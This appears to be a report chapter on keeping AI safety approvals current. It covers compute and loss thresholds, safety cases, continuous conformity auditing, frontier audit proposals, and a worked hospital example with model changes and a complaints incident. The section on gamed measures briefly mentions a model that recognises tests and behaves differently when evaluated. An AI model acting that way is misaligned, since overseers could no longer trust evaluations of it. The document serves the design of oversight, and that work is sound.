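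Some developers are considering a measure closer to capability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in using loss. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable at that stage without coming closer to the limit.

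The EU has a partial remedy for models that its threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. SB 53 has no equivalent, since California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

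## Putting the evidence together for a renewed approval

A legal trigger can force a hospital to reassess its assistant, but the safety committee still has to decide what the evidence supports. By the autumn the committee has test scores, tracker readings, complaints, signed records and a provider's report, all from different dates and some about different versions of the assistant. Engineers organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. If the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

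### From chemical plants to frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a plant was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules did not cover. With a safety case, the company itself has to argue that the system is safe, and the reviewer assumes it is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

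A poor safety case can be worse than none, because it reassures people. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that a plane with 30 years of service must be safe.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope sets out the version, safeguards and uses the case covers. The evidence is the test results and other facts, and the argument explains why they show that the system meets the objective. In their sketch for an AI model, the scope allows for a year of improvements to prompts and scaffolds, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the original training compute. Once the developer uses up this allowance, it needs a new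 case. Like the EU's one-third rule, the compute limit would be too high to catch most fine-tuning.

They also recommend checking the case's assumptions against live use. If a case rests on the assumption that a safeguard stops a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the share it actually stops. But they leave it to later research to work out when and how to update a case after release.

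### How a change spreads through the argument

Suppose the hospital claims that fewer than 1% of emergency messages go unnoticed, based on two results. The assistant misses at most 4.9% of emergencies, the upper bound from 60 trials with no misses, and nurses overlook at most 20% of the faulty drafts planted in their queues. Multiplying the two gives 0.98%.

The multiplication assumes that the faulty drafts in the nurses' test resemble the assistant's real mistakes. If the real ones are harder to spot, nurses could overlook nearly all of them, and the figure could be as high as 4.9%. Srivastava uses a general rule under which two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time may fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Using the product, 2%, requires evidence that they fail independently.

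A new model therefore weakens two parts of the argument. The hospital has to retest both the assistant on emergencies and the nurses, even though the nurses have not changed. A list of test results would not show the need to retest the nurses unless someone had written down the assumption.

Combining evidence from different parts of a system is still an unsolved problem, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. It also lists certification over a system's whole life as unsolved.

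### Approvals that lapse or lose their rating

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, recommends more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year and hold extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing parts, such as the API's behaviour. If a condition listed in a certificate changed materially, the certificate would lose its full rating until auditors had reviewed the change.

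The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with API access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months reproducing some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The third level includes automatic downgrading and requires several years of access to nearly everything in the company. According to the proposal, this level was not yet feasible in January but could be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. The field also has no agreed definition of a material change, so auditors would have to negotiate one for each certificate.

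In November 2026 Srivastava published R-BED, a scheme for any organisation that deploys AI. Each of its four activities can establish something the others can't.

| Activity | What it can establish | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Whether the evidence and the approval are still current | The committee meets before the approval expires |
| Monitoring | Whether a measure has crossed a limit set in advance | Clinicians grade 50 drafts a week |
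| Scheduled challenge | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails | Staff slip faulty drafts into the nurses' queues |
| Reassessment after an event | Whether particular evidence survives a change or incident | The hospital reruns some tests for a new model |

How often each activity happens depends on the possible harm and on how quickly someone would notice it. A missed heart attack can kill a patient before the model's monitoring detects a problem, so the emergency claim falls in the strictest of Srivastava's four tiers. That tier's defaults are a daily check of the monitoring signals, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the safeguards, and an approval that lasts at most 90 days. Srivastava describes these periods as illustrative, and no data support choosing them over others.

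A claim can be supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and Srivastava insists that unresolved does not mean safe. The distinction is useful because a committee under pressure can easily read "we found no problem" as "there is no problem".

### Automatic checks of conformity

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from one of Europe's official standards bodies, specifies how software could do much of the checking:

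1. The organisation lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to the system.
2. It turns each requirement into a measurement with a threshold and a frequency, in a file that software can read.
3. Software takes the measurements at those intervals and whenever the organisation deploys a new model.
4. If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives a conformity status. If they don't, it loses the status or has it adjusted.

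*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a version in which an outside auditor receives the data through a standard interface and a separate authority decides on the certificate. The institute also helped write the ETSI specification. ETSI (2026) presents the method as a way to meet the AI Act's monitoring duties, although the Act doesn't require it.

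The specification is most useful to the hospital because it lets one company's assessment draw on another's. The hospital's software could query the provider's latest results and change the assistant's status when those results changed. In September, this would have worked only if the provider's assessment had covered its serving software. The thresholds for any measurement that software repeats every day also need to come from a sequential test.

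DNV's *AssuranceOps* connects the assurance case to the automated steps that build and release a model. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, gives the example of a claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog. The claim depends on the vision model coping with low visibility and the navigation system staying reliable in those conditions. If engineers retrain the vision model, they have to test it in fog again, but they may be able to reuse some evidence about navigation.

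Companies already use products such as Vanta and Drata to collect security settings automatically. *AI Trust OS* (2026) argues that settings are not enough for AI, whose risks also depend on behaviour that only active tests can reveal. The hospital can automate its planted emergencies, since the assistant either flags a message or doesn't, but it can't judge the quality of a draft from any setting. Automatic certification has been hard even for ordinary cloud services. According to *EMERALD* (2025), an earlier European project called MEDINA built a common framework but didn't solve the problem of collecting evidence consistently across all the layers of a service.

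### What has been tried

Very little of this has been tried on a real AI system. Srivastava's only worked case is an invented customer-refund agent. He also lists seven hypotheses about whether his method helps, but no one has tested them. ETSI illustrates its specification with two example systems, one of them a support assistant that must not leak personal data. Fraunhofer FOKUS and DNV explain their methods without reporting a field trial. Evaluators have piloted the lowest level of frontier audit, but not the level at which certificates lose their rating automatically.

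Safety cases have been used for decades, including for self-driving cars. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are. FedRAMP's new certification for cloud services is the closest working example of an approval that lapses without fresh evidence, but it covers security, not the quality of an AI system's answers.

### The hospital's assurance case

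The table below combines these ideas for the message assistant. The limits and periods are examples, and a real committee would have to justify its own.

| Claim | Evidence | Depends on | Expires after | Trigger for early review | Action if the claim loses support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses fewer than 5% of emergencies | 60 planted emergencies, all flagged | Model, instructions, serving software, adult patients | 1 month | Change to any of these; a real missed emergency | Ignore the flags; nurses read every message on arrival |
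| Drafts are at most 3 points worse than January's | 400 graded drafts, then 50 a week | Model, instructions, search tool, serving software, adult patients | 6 months | Change to any of these; alarm from the weekly grading | Return to the last approved version or stop drafting |
| Nurses overlook at most 20% of faulty drafts | Faulty drafts slipped into their queues | The model's typical mistakes; nurses' workload | 3 months | New model; sudden fall in editing | A second nurse checks each draft |
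| The assistant can't open another patient's record | January security test; an automated attempt every hour | The server's limit; the writer being the patient | 1 year | An attempt that succeeds; new tool or clinic | Switch off the search tool |
| The provider's service has not changed | Provider's notices; hourly log-probability tracking | Honest notices; access to log probabilities | 1 day | A notice or an alarm | Rerun the planted emergencies that day |
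| The model refuses dangerous requests | Provider's published tests | Model, provider's safeguards | When the provider retires the version | New model or safeguards | Run the hospital's own refusal tests |

The approval lasts 90 days, but it ends sooner if the evidence in any of the first four rows expires and nobody replaces it. For each row, the hospital names a person who can take the action without waiting for the committee to meet.

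### A new model in March

In early March the provider announces that a new model will replace the old one on April 1. The "Depends on" column lists the model for emergencies, drafts, the nurses' test and refusals, but not for the record-access test, so that result remains valid. The old version keeps its approval until the provider switches it off.

The hospital runs the new version in the background, where it can't affect patients. The new version passes the non-inferiority test on drafts for 400 messages, with 90% of them acceptable. The 40 unacceptable drafts are examples of its typical mistakes, so the hospital adds them to the nurses' queues without telling them. The nurses overlook three. The upper bound on the rate at which they miss unacceptable drafts is 18%, within the limit of 20%.

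The new version flags 59 of 60 planted emergencies. The one miss raises the upper bound on its miss rate to 7.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The hospital needs to decide how many messages to test, and how many misses it will accept, before it starts. One miss in 93 messages would bring the bound just under 5%, but if the hospital adds the extra 33 messages only after seeing a miss, a version that really misses 5% of emergencies has a 7.3% chance of passing, instead of 4.6% with the original 60.

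The committee continues the old approval until the end of March and restricts the new version from April 1. The new version may write drafts, but nurses ignore its flags and read every message on arrival, as they did before the hospital had an assistant. Srivastava's rules require a restriction to block the route to harm. Limiting the new version to 5% of patients would not qualify, because those patients would be unprotected. The hospital then plans a larger test of 124 new messages and will accept up to two misses. The assistant misses one, and the committee lifts the restriction.

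If the provider had switched models without notice, the hospital would have had no old version to fall back on. The tracker would have raised an alarm, and the hospital would have had to impose the restriction before running the tests.

### A rise in complaints in October

Patients normally make about four complaints a month about the replies, but in October they make 12. If complaints arrived independently, a month with 12 or more would happen by chance about once in 1,000 months. Complaints often aren't independent, though, since one news story can prompt several. The count also doesn't show which claim is in doubt. A clinician therefore reads all 12 that day.

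Nine patients found the replies curt, probably because of May's instructions to keep them short. Three had described urgent symptoms and waited more than a day for an answer, and one of them ended up in intensive care. Srivastava's defaults for a severe harm that has already happened are to stop the system and review it, so the hospital suspends the assistant that afternoon.

It reruns the planted emergencies, and the assistant flags all 60. The tracker shows no change in the model. Neither result is a reason to resume, because three real patients are better evidence about real use than 60 invented ones. The three real cases suggest that the planted messages differ from real messages in some way that affects whether the assistant flags them.

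After two days, staff find the cause. In September another team gave patients a longer form in the hospital's phone app, and the connector cuts off messages after 1,000 characters. All three patients had mentioned their worst symptom at the end. Nobody had listed the app as something the assistant depended on, so the change triggered no review.

The hospital removes the cut-off and writes 60 long messages, each with an emergency near the end. The assistant flags all of them. Staff add the app to the table and the long messages to the monthly test, in line with Srivastava's requirement that every failure lead to at least one change in the tests. The committee allows the assistant back on the condition that nurses read every message on arrival for a month. It also asks clinicians to review the instructions about length.

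If staff had not found the cause, the suspension would have continued. It should have a deadline, after which the committee withdraws the approval, because an open-ended suspension leaves nurses with no plan for working without the assistant. The committee would also be right to withdraw the approval if the cause lay with the provider, who would neither explain nor repair it.

### Cost and false alarms

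The hospital's checks take about 270 hours a year: 60 hours to write 60 new test emergencies a month at five minutes each, 130 to grade 50 drafts a week at three minutes each, and 80 for two full comparisons of model versions. If each of 1,000 weekly drafts saves a nurse one minute, the assistant saves about 870 hours a year, and the checks take up nearly a third of that. A clinic with 100 messages a week would save only 87 hours a year, less than the time needed to run the same checks.

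Small clinics that use the same assistant with the same instructions could share the work by pooling their planted emergencies and graded drafts. Each would then need to test only its own connections and staff. A clinic that can neither share the work nor do it alone has a good reason not to use the assistant for urgent messages.

Audits of whole companies cost far more. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, $300,000 to $600,000 for its lowest level, $1 million or more for the next, and several million dollars a year for the top two. Large developers could afford this, but there may not be enough qualified auditors. The paper estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

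More monitors also mean more false alarms, and people who get too many stop paying attention. Srivastava proposes monitoring only signals that bear on a stated claim, and bringing in senior staff when reviewers fall behind, since "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". This identifies the overload but doesn't reduce it. The hospital can do more by automating the first response. When the tracker raises an alarm, software can send the planted emergencies within minutes and call a person only if the assistant misses one. Staff may still be tempted to raise a threshold to avoid annoying alarms, so the hospital should require approval for any new threshold.

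### Gamed measures and paid auditors

Once an approval depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without improving what it measures. If managers praise nurses for editing fewer drafts, nurses will edit less whether or not the drafts get better. A provider could train its model on a customer's test messages, deliberately or by accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that companies promise not to keep or train on auditors' questions, and that auditors hide unusual markers in the questions so they can later check whether a model was trained on them. It also recommends that auditors set their pass marks in advance but stay free to investigate anything unexpected.

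These measures work better against people than against a model that recognises tests. The hospital's best protection is to compare planted cases with real ones, as it did in October, but it can do this only for failures that someone notices.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire a more agreeable one next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore says that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, and that the industry should make progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. For example, insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Regulators could also pay from a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. The paper recommends none of these yet because there is little evidence on which works. Several of its authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including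 METR and Apollo Research, so they have both expertise in audits and an interest in the demand for them.

Continuous audits may make auditors more dependent on their clients, because an auditor with a contract for several years has more income to lose by offending its client than one hired for three weeks. But the long-term auditor also sees more, and a company that dismissed it partway through the contract would have to explain why. The strongest safeguard would be to have the auditor paid by someone who wants to know about problems.

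### Weak early tests and harms that can't be undone

A company could promise monitoring as an excuse to test less before release, and it has less reason to finish a promised study quickly once its product is on sale. Under Srivastava's rules, a claim about a severe harm has to be supported before full release, and an absence of reported problems counts as unresolved if nobody was monitoring for them. Before accepting monitoring in place of an early test, a regulator could ask the company to show that its monitoring works by planting a failure and measuring how long the monitor takes to find it.

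The most serious objection is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch requires the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be less than one in ten million per year. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this from experience would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A monitor can watch for warning signs, such as a model helping with one step of an attack, but the first complete failure may come without any.

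For harms of this kind, the case must show in advance that the system lacks the ability to cause them or that its safeguards would hold. Monitoring can reveal that an assumption no longer holds, for example because users can now afford a larger token budget than the evaluators tested. That helps only if someone can still act on it, which is doubtful for a model whose weights are already public. Buhl and colleagues expect that arguments based on inability will fail as models become more capable, and they acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to support the alternatives reliably. They say developers should not deploy sufficiently dangerous systems until they can.
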